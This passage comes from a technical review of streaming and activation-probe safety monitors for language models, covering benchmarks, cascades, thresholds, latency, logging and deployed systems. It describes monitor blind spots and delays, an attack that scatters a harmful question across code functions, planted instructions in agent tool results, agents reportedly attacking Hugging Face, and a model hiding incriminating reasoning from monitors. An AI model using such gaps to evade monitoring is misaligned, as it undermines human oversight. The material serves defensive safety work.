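The Streaming Content Monitor avoids most of the extra false alarms because it learns from labels for both tokens and whole replies. For the token labels, a language model marked the harmful sentences, and software then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. The *SingProbe Technical Report* criticises these labels as noisy, since a word's harmfulness usually depends on its context.

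During training, one output scores each token and another scores the whole reply from its last token. The loss combines both tasks with a term that encourages the outputs to agree:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{hol}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\ln\big(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}} \max_i c_i\big)$$

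Here $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the probability that the whole reply is harmful, and $c_i$ is the score of token $i$. If $c_{\text{hol}}$ is 0.9 but no token scores above 0.1, the agreement term is 1.66. If one token scores 0.9, the term falls to 0.09. After training, Li and colleagues remove the output that scores the whole reply, and the monitor stops a reply once four tokens have scored above the threshold.

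The main measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless replies. On a 100-point scale, the 1.5B monitor scored 97.9, compared with 98.2 for the 1.5B classifier that read finished replies. The 7B monitor scored 97.5, compared with 92.8 for the 7B classifier. But the 7B classifier also scored lower than the 1.5B classifier, so its training may simply have gone badly.

The 7B monitor in *PGuard* performed much worse on unfamiliar data. Its F1 was 0.973 on FineHarm but averaged 0.782 across eight test sets. It also flagged 9.1% of replies in harmless WildChat conversations.

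Yu and colleagues tested the effect of training on unfinished conversations more directly. They trained SentGuard once on finished conversations alone and once with unfinished ones added. On WildGuardTest, the addition raised the share of harmful replies caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%. Yu and colleagues argue that the gain reflects more than a lower threshold because detection also improved at later sentences. But a lower threshold would have improved later detection too, and the comparison does not include false-alarm rates.

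### Full-response and streaming guards on the same tests

Qwen3Guard has a generative version, which writes a verdict on finished text, and a streaming version, which scores each token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the loss from streaming as modest. Two other groups compared the 8B versions on eight sets of replies each, counting replies that Qwen3Guard labelled "controversial" as unsafe. In *PGuard*, the average F1 was 0.866 for the generative version and 0.830 for the streaming version. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the averages were 0.860 and 0.849, respectively.

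These gaps don't measure the effect of later text alone, because the versions were also trained differently and differ in how readily they flag a reply. The generative version wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless WildChat replies, and the streaming version 1.9%. Lowering the streaming version's threshold might therefore have narrowed the gap in F1.

Yu and colleagues also ran both versions on growing prefixes. Averaged over five datasets, the generative version caught 77.9% of harmful replies within two sentences, and the streaming version caught 69.6%. But the generative version flagged 18.5% of harmless replies at some point, compared with 9.3% for the streaming version. SentGuard did better than both, catching 90.5% of harmful replies and flagging 7.4% of harmless ones.

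PGuard's best variants reached an average F1 of 0.858 with Qwen3-8B and 0.860 with Qwen3.5-9B, between the scores of the two versions of Qwen3Guard. On XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, these variants wrongly blocked about 4.5% of replies, compared with 0.45% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version. PGuard's F1 advantage over that version therefore does not hold at an equal false-alarm rate.

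An online monitor can improve by using earlier activations, without waiting for later tokens. In PGuard, one variant judges each position from that position's activations alone, while others also maintain a summary of earlier activations. Adding the summary raised F1 from 0.815 to 0.858 with Qwen3-8B and from 0.795 to 0.860 with Qwen3.5-9B. These gains are larger than the gap between the two versions of Qwen3Guard.

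SingProbe had the highest average F1 in its own tests of replies, 0.873 with the model Ling-3.0-flash. That figure is based on the highest score at any point in the finished reply, so it doesn't measure early detection.

### How early the alarms come

Li and colleagues report a macro F1 above 0.95 after their monitor sees 18% of the tokens on average, but they calculated these two numbers separately. The F1 counts an alarm at any token, even the last, while 18% is the average position at which the monitor stopped harmful replies. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% of tokens and just over 80% within the first 30%. If it had to decide at the 18% mark, it would catch between about half and just over 80% of harmful replies, well below the 95% to 98% it catches when an alarm at any token counts.

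The average also leaves out harmless replies, which the monitor has to read to the end before it can clear them. About 44% of the replies in FineHarm are harmful. Ignoring errors, the average share of a reply that the monitor reads is therefore

$$0.44 \times 18\% + 0.56 \times 100\% \approx 64\%$$

*PGuard* reports that 86.3% of detected unsafe replies triggered an alarm within the first 10% of their tokens. This figure excludes the unsafe replies that PGuard missed. If PGuard detected 85% of all unsafe replies, for example, it would have caught only 73% of them by that point.

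Measuring delay as a percentage of a reply's length can also be misleading. SentGuard read 26.7% of the tokens before its first alarm on BeaverTails but only 4.7% on WildGuardTest, which makes it look almost six times as fast on the second dataset. Yu and colleagues report that stopping early saved an average of 64 tokens per reply on BeaverTails and 451 on WildGuardTest. These savings imply average reply lengths of about 87 and 473 tokens, so SentGuard needed about the same amount of text on both datasets, roughly 23 tokens on BeaverTails and 22 on WildGuardTest.

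Earlier alarms may also come with more misses. For InternLM3-8B's replies on the WildGuard data, Kelp's median alarm came after 10.8% of the reply and TRACE's after 17.0%. But TRACE caught 87.0% of harmful replies and Kelp 82.4%, though TRACE's false-alarm rate was slightly higher (8.1% versus 6.7%).

None of these positions shows how long after the onset of harm the alarm came, which is the delay measured in change detection. An alarm after 20 tokens is late if the harm began at token 2 and premature if it began at token 100. SingProbe's developers built SingStreamBench to test this delay. A language model judged each reply sentence by sentence, along with the preceding text, to find the sentence where the reply became unsafe. People then checked a core set of 210 examples. Some replies have a long harmless introduction before the harm. Others are safe refusals of harmful requests, or safe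 continuations of openings that lead to harm elsewhere in the benchmark.

On this core set, SingProbe's token scores had an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.890 for the best streaming version of Qwen3Guard. On FineHarm, their best results were almost equal. Kelp ranked whole replies slightly better than SingProbe on the core set (0.994 versus 0.992), but its token AUROC was 0.909. A detector can therefore identify harmful replies very well and still give high scores before the harm begins. Token AUROC is a better test of timing, but it does not measure how many tokens pass between the start of the harm and the alarm at a particular threshold.

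### Added latency

Detectors that read activations add little delay. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, detection increased the time between tokens by less than 0.5% with prompts of 8,192 tokens and up to 32 simultaneous requests. Checking the prompt as well increased the time to the first token by about 1% to 2%.

*PGuard* reports increases of up to 3.1% in the time per token and 3.6% in the time to the first token. When scores are computed every ten tokens, a risky token may not be scored until nine more have been generated. At 50 tokens per second, that is a delay of 0.18 seconds, far longer than the computation itself takes. Running a second large guard model raised the total serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the protected model alone.

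Yu and colleagues simulated the delay SentGuard adds to replies of 16 short sentences, assuming each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the protected model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to a reply, but running the checks while the model kept writing added 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second. The user still has to wait while the model writes the first sentence, because SentGuard can't check it until it is complete. At 20 tokens per second, writing a ten-token sentence takes half a second.

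### Fixed texts and free generation

Most of these results come from teacher forcing, often on replies written by a different model. Replaying a model's own reply gives the same activations as generating it, apart from the technical differences described earlier. The larger concern is that a detector may behave differently on text that the protected model would not have written.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* includes tests of both kinds. In one, Ling-3.0-flash and the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny processed fixed replies from three existing datasets. In the other, they wrote their own replies to prompts from the same datasets. The table shows SingProbe's F1 scores.

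| Dataset | Flash, fixed replies | Flash, own replies | Tiny, fixed replies | Tiny, own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.865 | 0.660 |
| WildGuard | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.768 | 0.488 |
| XSTest | 0.893 | 0.541 | 0.859 | 0.270 |

The scores fell sharply, but much of the drop could be because few of the replies were unsafe. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Its F1 is 0.94 if half the replies are unsafe, but 0.63 if only 2% are, because more than half of its alarms are then false. On XSTest, SingProbe had an F1 of 0.541 but an accuracy of 98.7% on Ling-3.0-flash's own replies.

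The fixed replies came with labels from their datasets, but the new replies had none, so SingProbe's developers compared each detector's verdicts with the majority verdict of three others. If SingProbe correctly flagged a reply that most of the others missed, the test would count this as an error. Each detector was also judged against a different set of detectors, which makes the scores hard to compare.

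SingProbe's hallucination tests use AUROC, which does not depend on the share of positive examples, so a difference in that share can't explain a gap in scores. With Ling-3.0-flash, the average AUROC was 0.801 on fixed answers and 0.727 on answers the model generated itself. But the two tests had no datasets in common and used different sources of labels, so the gap can't be attributed to the model generating its own answers. A better-controlled experiment would compare the model's own replies with another model's replies to the same prompts, using the same judges and equal shares of harmful replies.

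### Predicting the continuation before blocking

SingProbe's developers tested whether its risk score can predict unsafe continuations. They recorded the score at the end of 500 harmless reply openings, then had Ling-3.0-flash write eight continuations of each. Another guard model classified about 2% of the continuations as unsafe for the openings with the lowest scores, and 43% for those with the highest.

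Since the openings were harmless, SingProbe's scores could not have reflected harm already in the reply, but they could have reflected the request. The test mixed 350 openings from unsafe examples with 150 from safe ones, so a score that only separated harmful requests from harmless ones would also have predicted some of the difference.

FreoStream uses prediction to check alarms. When its streaming guard flags a token, a second version of the same small model summarizes how the reply will probably continue, reasons about its safety and outputs its own verdict. The system blocks the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe". FreoStream predicts the content of the next tokens from the prefix instead of waiting for them, as fixed-lag smoothing would.

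Wang and colleagues built the system on the 0.6B streaming version of Qwen3Guard and tested it with GPT-4o as the protected model. The table shows averages over four sets of harmless but sensitive requests and four sets of attacks.

| Guard | Over-refusal of harmless requests | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, streaming | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, finished reply | 17.1% | 30.3% |
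| Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming | 11.4% | 24.0% |
| FreoStream without the prediction step | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| FreoStream without the extra safety training | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| FreoStream | 7.2% | 12.5% |

The guard that read finished replies blocked fewer harmless ones than the streaming guard of the same size, but it let more attacks through. A higher blocking threshold would produce the same pattern, and the two guards were also trained differently, so this result doesn't show that the additional text made the guard's classifications worse.

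The prediction step accounts for almost all of the reduction in over-refusal, from 28.7% to 7.2%. It can only cancel blocks, so it also let slightly more attacks through. The prediction uses only the prefix and the guard's training, so many of the base guard's false alarms must have come from how it used the available text, not from missing later tokens.

The extra safety training explains most of the reduction in successful attacks. It combines a gradient $g_s$ from token-level safety labels with the part of another gradient, $g_r$, that points in the same direction. With the settings Wang and colleagues used, the result is

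$$g = g_s + \frac{\langle g_r, g_s\rangle}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s = \left(1 + \frac{\langle g_r, g_s\rangle}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\right) g_s$$

If the calculation covers all the weights at once, the data on predicting and reasoning affects only the size of each update, not its direction. Much of the improvement may then come from ordinary training on token labels.

The second check also takes time, and the protected model keeps writing during the check. If the verifier generates 200 tokens of prediction and reasoning at 100 tokens per second, a harmful reply can continue for two seconds after the first alarm. If the protected model writes 50 tokens per second, the user would see another 100 tokens unless the service held them back.

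## Choosing between immediate and later checks in deployment

Holding text back for a second check makes the user wait, but releasing it may do harm that a later check cannot undo. A service faces this choice several times in one conversation, each time with a different deadline. For agents, which are language models that act through software tools, the service must also decide whether to run each tool call.

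| Decision | Deadline | If the check wrongly allows it | If the check wrongly stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a token | Milliseconds, or the length of the buffer | The user has read it | The user can ask again |
| Run a tool call | The moment the software runs it | A backup may restore a deleted file, but nobody can recall leaked data | The task takes longer or fails |
| Continue to the next turn | While the user reads and types | The service can still refuse later turns | The user can rephrase |
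| Suspend an account, investigate or retrain the model | Hours to weeks after the session | More harm may follow before the next review | The user can appeal, and developers can restore the old weights |

The same score can justify different responses depending on how soon a decision must be made. A 0.3 probability of harm at the word "overdose" may justify holding back the next sentence, but it is a poor reason to suspend the account, since that decision can wait for the rest of the reply and the user's later messages.

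### A finished turn in an unfinished conversation

A check of a turn is offline once the model has finished that turn. A forecast about the next message is still online, because the finished turn is only a prefix of the conversation. Suppose a reply containing the words "how to overdose" turns out to be a prevention leaflet. Rereading the reply can show what the phrase meant, but it can't show whether the user is really a worried parent, and the next message may ask for a lethal dose.

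The pause between turns often lasts many seconds, which is long enough to append a question to the transcript or run a larger classifier. The result comes too late to change the reply, but the service can use it to set a stricter threshold for the next turn.

A model's reply can also expose an attack that was hidden in the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered the words of a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble them. A classifier that read only the input missed these prompts, but the attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer, because it put the words back together. The researchers therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads text rather than activations. It reads the prompt first, then keeps judging the reply in that context as the model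 writes it.

### When interrupting is worth the cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the rest of the reply is harmful, $L$ the loss that stopping now would avoid, and $C$ the cost of stopping a harmless reply. If the only options are to stop now or let the reply finish, stopping is better when

$$p\,L > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If $L = 4$ and $C = 1$, the service should stop the reply when $p$ exceeds 0.2. At $p = 0.3$, the expected loss is $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$ from stopping and $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ from continuing.

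Waiting can be better than either. In the earlier forecasting example, the next sentence raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9 a quarter of the time and otherwise lowers it to 0.1. If the service holds that sentence back and then decides, it will stop the reply in the first case and release it in the second. The expected cost is

$$0.25 \times (0.1 \times 1) + 0.75 \times (0.1 \times 4) = 0.325$$

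Waiting therefore reduces the loss by 0.375 compared with stopping at once, and is worthwhile if the delay to the user adds less loss than that. Apart from the delay, waiting while holding back the text can't make the best decision worse, because the service could always ignore the new evidence.

Without a buffer, the user reads the sentence while the service waits. If a harmful reply does a quarter of its damage in that sentence, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.55, which is still below 0.7. If it does half its damage, the expected loss is 0.775, and the service should stop immediately. The loss $L$ also shrinks as a harmful reply proceeds, because stopping cannot undo what the user has already read.

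These calculations need a probability calibrated for the service's own traffic, where harmful replies may be much rarer than in the probe's training data.

### Pausing an irreversible action

If an agent runs a command to delete a company's only copy of a database, all the damage happens at once, so letting the command run while a slower check continues is no better than having no check. But the software can usually hold a command for several minutes while the check finishes, whereas a person reading a chat reply will notice a pause of a few seconds.

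Suppose running a harmful command causes a loss of 1,000 and wrongly blocking a harmless one causes a loss of 1. The threshold for blocking is then a probability of harm of $1/1001$, or about 0.1%. Among commands with exactly that probability, the service would block about 1,000 harmless ones for each harmful one. Pausing a command for review causes a smaller loss than wrongly blocking it. If that loss is 0.05 and the review always reaches the right answer, review is better than running the command unchecked whenever the probability of harm exceeds $0.05/1000$, or 0.005%.

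Real reviews are sometimes wrong, so the true threshold would be higher. The service can also reduce $L$ instead of improving the detector. With a recent backup, deleting the database might lose only an hour of work, so a check after the session might be enough, but a backup can't reverse the disclosure of a password.

### Setting a threshold for agents

A low threshold is useful only if developers know how many false alarms it will cause. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested activation monitors with thresholds set in advance for false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%. In one test, a Qwen2.5-7B agent read an AgentDojo tool result containing planted instructions, and the monitors then predicted whether the agent would follow them.

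The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if a probe raised an alarm on any attempt in which the agent behaved safely. One probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once. The main probe, which used only the last token, detected two. At the 10% threshold, the main probe detected 20 but also raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%).

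A monitor that used only text and information about the tools did about as well, detecting two cases at the first threshold and 22 at the second. The test therefore provides no evidence that activations helped. Counting ten attempts together makes false alarms more likely than in a service that runs each task once. Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases and describes the evidence as insufficient.

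The paper also shows how much harmless data a threshold requires. Suppose developers set it at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless tasks. If more than a share $\alpha$ of harmless tasks would exceed that threshold in deployment, the chance that all $m$ scored below it is less than $(1-\alpha)^m$. For 95% confidence this has to be at most 0.05, so

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

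Setting a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5% per task requires 59 independent harmless tasks, 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995. Repeated attempts at the same task do not count as independent. In another test, on web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases and set no threshold.

Even enough calibration data does not guarantee the false-alarm rate if deployment differs from the calibration tasks. For AgentDojo, which had 100 harmless calibration cases, the method's upper bound on the false-alarm rate of the 10% threshold was 8.9%, but the rate in the test was more than twice that.

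### Anthropic's production cascade

A cascade reduces the cost of false alarms by giving the first detector a milder action than blocking. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe monitors every exchange during generation. If its score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the text. The final score combines the two logits:

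$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −4, the combined logit is −0.7. With a blocking threshold of 0, the exchange would be allowed despite the probe's positive score. The classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses, because it runs only on exchanges the probe flags.

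Anthropic ran the system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring real traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Some flags may have been correct, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of traffic.

The table compares four generations of the system. The last column shows how many attack strategies got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

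| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic flagged | Serious attacks found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The reduction in compute comes mainly from the first stage. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the smaller one had to read all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the compute. The probe replaces that classifier and adds almost no compute of its own.

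The evidence for fewer false alarms is weaker. The paper compares the new system's 0.05% with the 0.38% that an earlier Anthropic study reported, but two other systems in the paper's table flagged less traffic than the new system did.

The figures in the last column are also based on few events. Testers found one serious attack in about 198,000 attempts on the new system. At the previous cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The results support a large reduction in compute without a clear loss of protection.

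### Google DeepMind's cascade

Kramár and colleagues use their probe differently. It decides the clear cases alone and sends only uncertain ones to a language model. With two thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$ and a probe score $f$, the rule is

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & f \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1 < f < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & f \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

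A very high probe score is enough for a verdict here, while in Anthropic's system every alarm goes through the second classifier.

The probe alone cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its weighted test error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The cascade could have a lower error because the probe was sometimes right when Flash was wrong. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost level.

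The advantage in error is uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap. The paper is also inconsistent about how often the most accurate cascade used Flash, giving 8% of prompts in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts cost the same to check, these shares would imply about one twelfth and one thirty-third of the cost of running Flash on every prompt.

The error measure includes a judgement about how serious each kind of error is. It gives a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless questions about cybersecurity. Because these weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, a single missed attack counts for more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, missing one counts about as much as 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

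The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many. For the design they selected, this change reduced the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6%, but increased the false-alarm rate on long harmless prompts from 0.4% to 1.2%.

The study covers only inputs, so its results concern decisions made before the first token of a reply. Kramár and colleagues report that the findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. The cascade's error figures come from test sets, not from that deployment.

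### Activation monitors in current products

By late 2026, OpenAI also used activation classifiers for sensitive subjects that could stop an unsafe answer during generation. Its system card for GPT-5.6 describes these classifiers, which protect two versions of the model, Sol and Terra.

According to a summary of the card by NeuralTrust, a security company, when the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether to block the reply or resume it. This is the waiting option from the earlier calculation. If the second check corrects a false alarm, the user experiences only a short pause.

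The service can also make the remaining errors less harmful. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 scores about as well as the older Opus 4.8 in areas where its safety classifiers trigger, which suggests that its users may also get a weaker answer rather than none.

Anthropic uses a cascade similar to its earlier one to guard against cyber misuse of Claude Opus 5. According to NeuralTrust, a probe screens the activations of all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a trained language-model classifier.

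OpenAI uses activation monitors on agents during training and testing as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company introduced after its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

1. Activation classifiers run at every sampled token.
2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation and examine tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity.
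3. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern.
4. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the responsible teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The first stage works token by token, but the human response can take up to an hour. At 50 tokens per second, an agent could write 180,000 tokens in that time. This part of the system can limit a long attack but can't prevent a single destructive command. OpenAI relies on other measures for that, such as isolating the agents from the internet.

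The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the model activity it covers, though this varies widely between tasks. OpenAI does not break the figure down by stage, but probes use very little computation, so most of it probably comes from the investigators.

### Monitors of text, reasoning and actions

Other recent systems make similar decisions from different evidence, so their results are of little use for judging how well activation probes work. NeuralTrust describes a second monitor for GPT-5.6 that checks conversations in two stages. A fast classifier looks for biological or cybersecurity topics, then a model trained to reason about safety examines the conversations the classifier flags.

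OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor for agents based on GPT-6 Astra. Its classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and let the agent continue. When developers use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task simply stops, so a false alarm can be more disruptive for them.

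OpenAI warns that the system may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. Like long replies, these tasks give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that this monitoring covers all use of Astra with tools outside the company and uses significant computing power. It also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. A monitor that depends on this reasoning may therefore have less evidence, however long the check is delayed. The overview does not test whether activations would fill this gap.

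Developers still run some checks after a session ends. Tarre (March 2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the tool use and reasoning of its internal coding agents after their sessions ended, and sent suspicious cases to people. A risk report from Anthropic also lists automatic offline monitoring of how its staff use the coding agent Claude Code.

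Later review can also connect events that look harmless on their own. The safeguards for GPT-5.6 include automated systems that search across conversations for unsafe patterns that, according to OpenAI, would not be clear from any single moment. A faster probe on each reply could not replace these systems, because part of the evidence is in other conversations.

### What the logs have to keep

A later analysis can use only what the service has saved. To reconstruct what an activation monitor had available, the log needs:

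- the token IDs of the whole exchange, including the system prompt and tool results
- the exact version of the model and any changes to its context or cache
- the version of the probe, its threshold and its score at each token
- the time of each alarm, tool call and intervention

Activations are much larger than the text. A vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes about 8 kilobytes, while a token ID fits into 4 bytes. For a 1,000-token reply, one layer takes about 8 megabytes, and 40 layers take over 300 megabytes. Gao measured 4 to 41 mebibytes for the activations from a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the length of the text.

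Most services can save the tokens and recompute the activations for the few transcripts they investigate. Small numerical differences between the recomputed and original activations should rarely matter. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found that, on a fixed prompt, they still worked when the batch size or numerical precision differed from those used in training. But if a service replaces a model and deletes its weights, saved activations are the only way to test a new probe on what the old model computed.

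Saving activations also makes sense when developers expect to reuse them many times. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing them on disk for training single-layer probes, because this makes it faster to try new designs. They note that Anthropic's researchers recommend regenerating activations instead, and they attribute the difference to Anthropic's use of many layers, which multiplies the storage needed. A service could combine the two approaches by keeping one layer's activations for a small sample of traffic and only the tokens for the rest. Either kind of log may contain private conversations, so Gao recommends restricting access and keeping as little as possible.

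When a monitor stops a reply at token 20, the logs can't show whether the next tokens would have been harmful. Retraining a probe with all stopped replies labelled as harmful would train it to repeat its own false alarms. Developers can instead estimate the risk by resampling continuations from the saved prefix without showing them to the user. Agents would need simulated tools for this, because a continuation with real tools could carry out the action that the monitor was meant to prevent.
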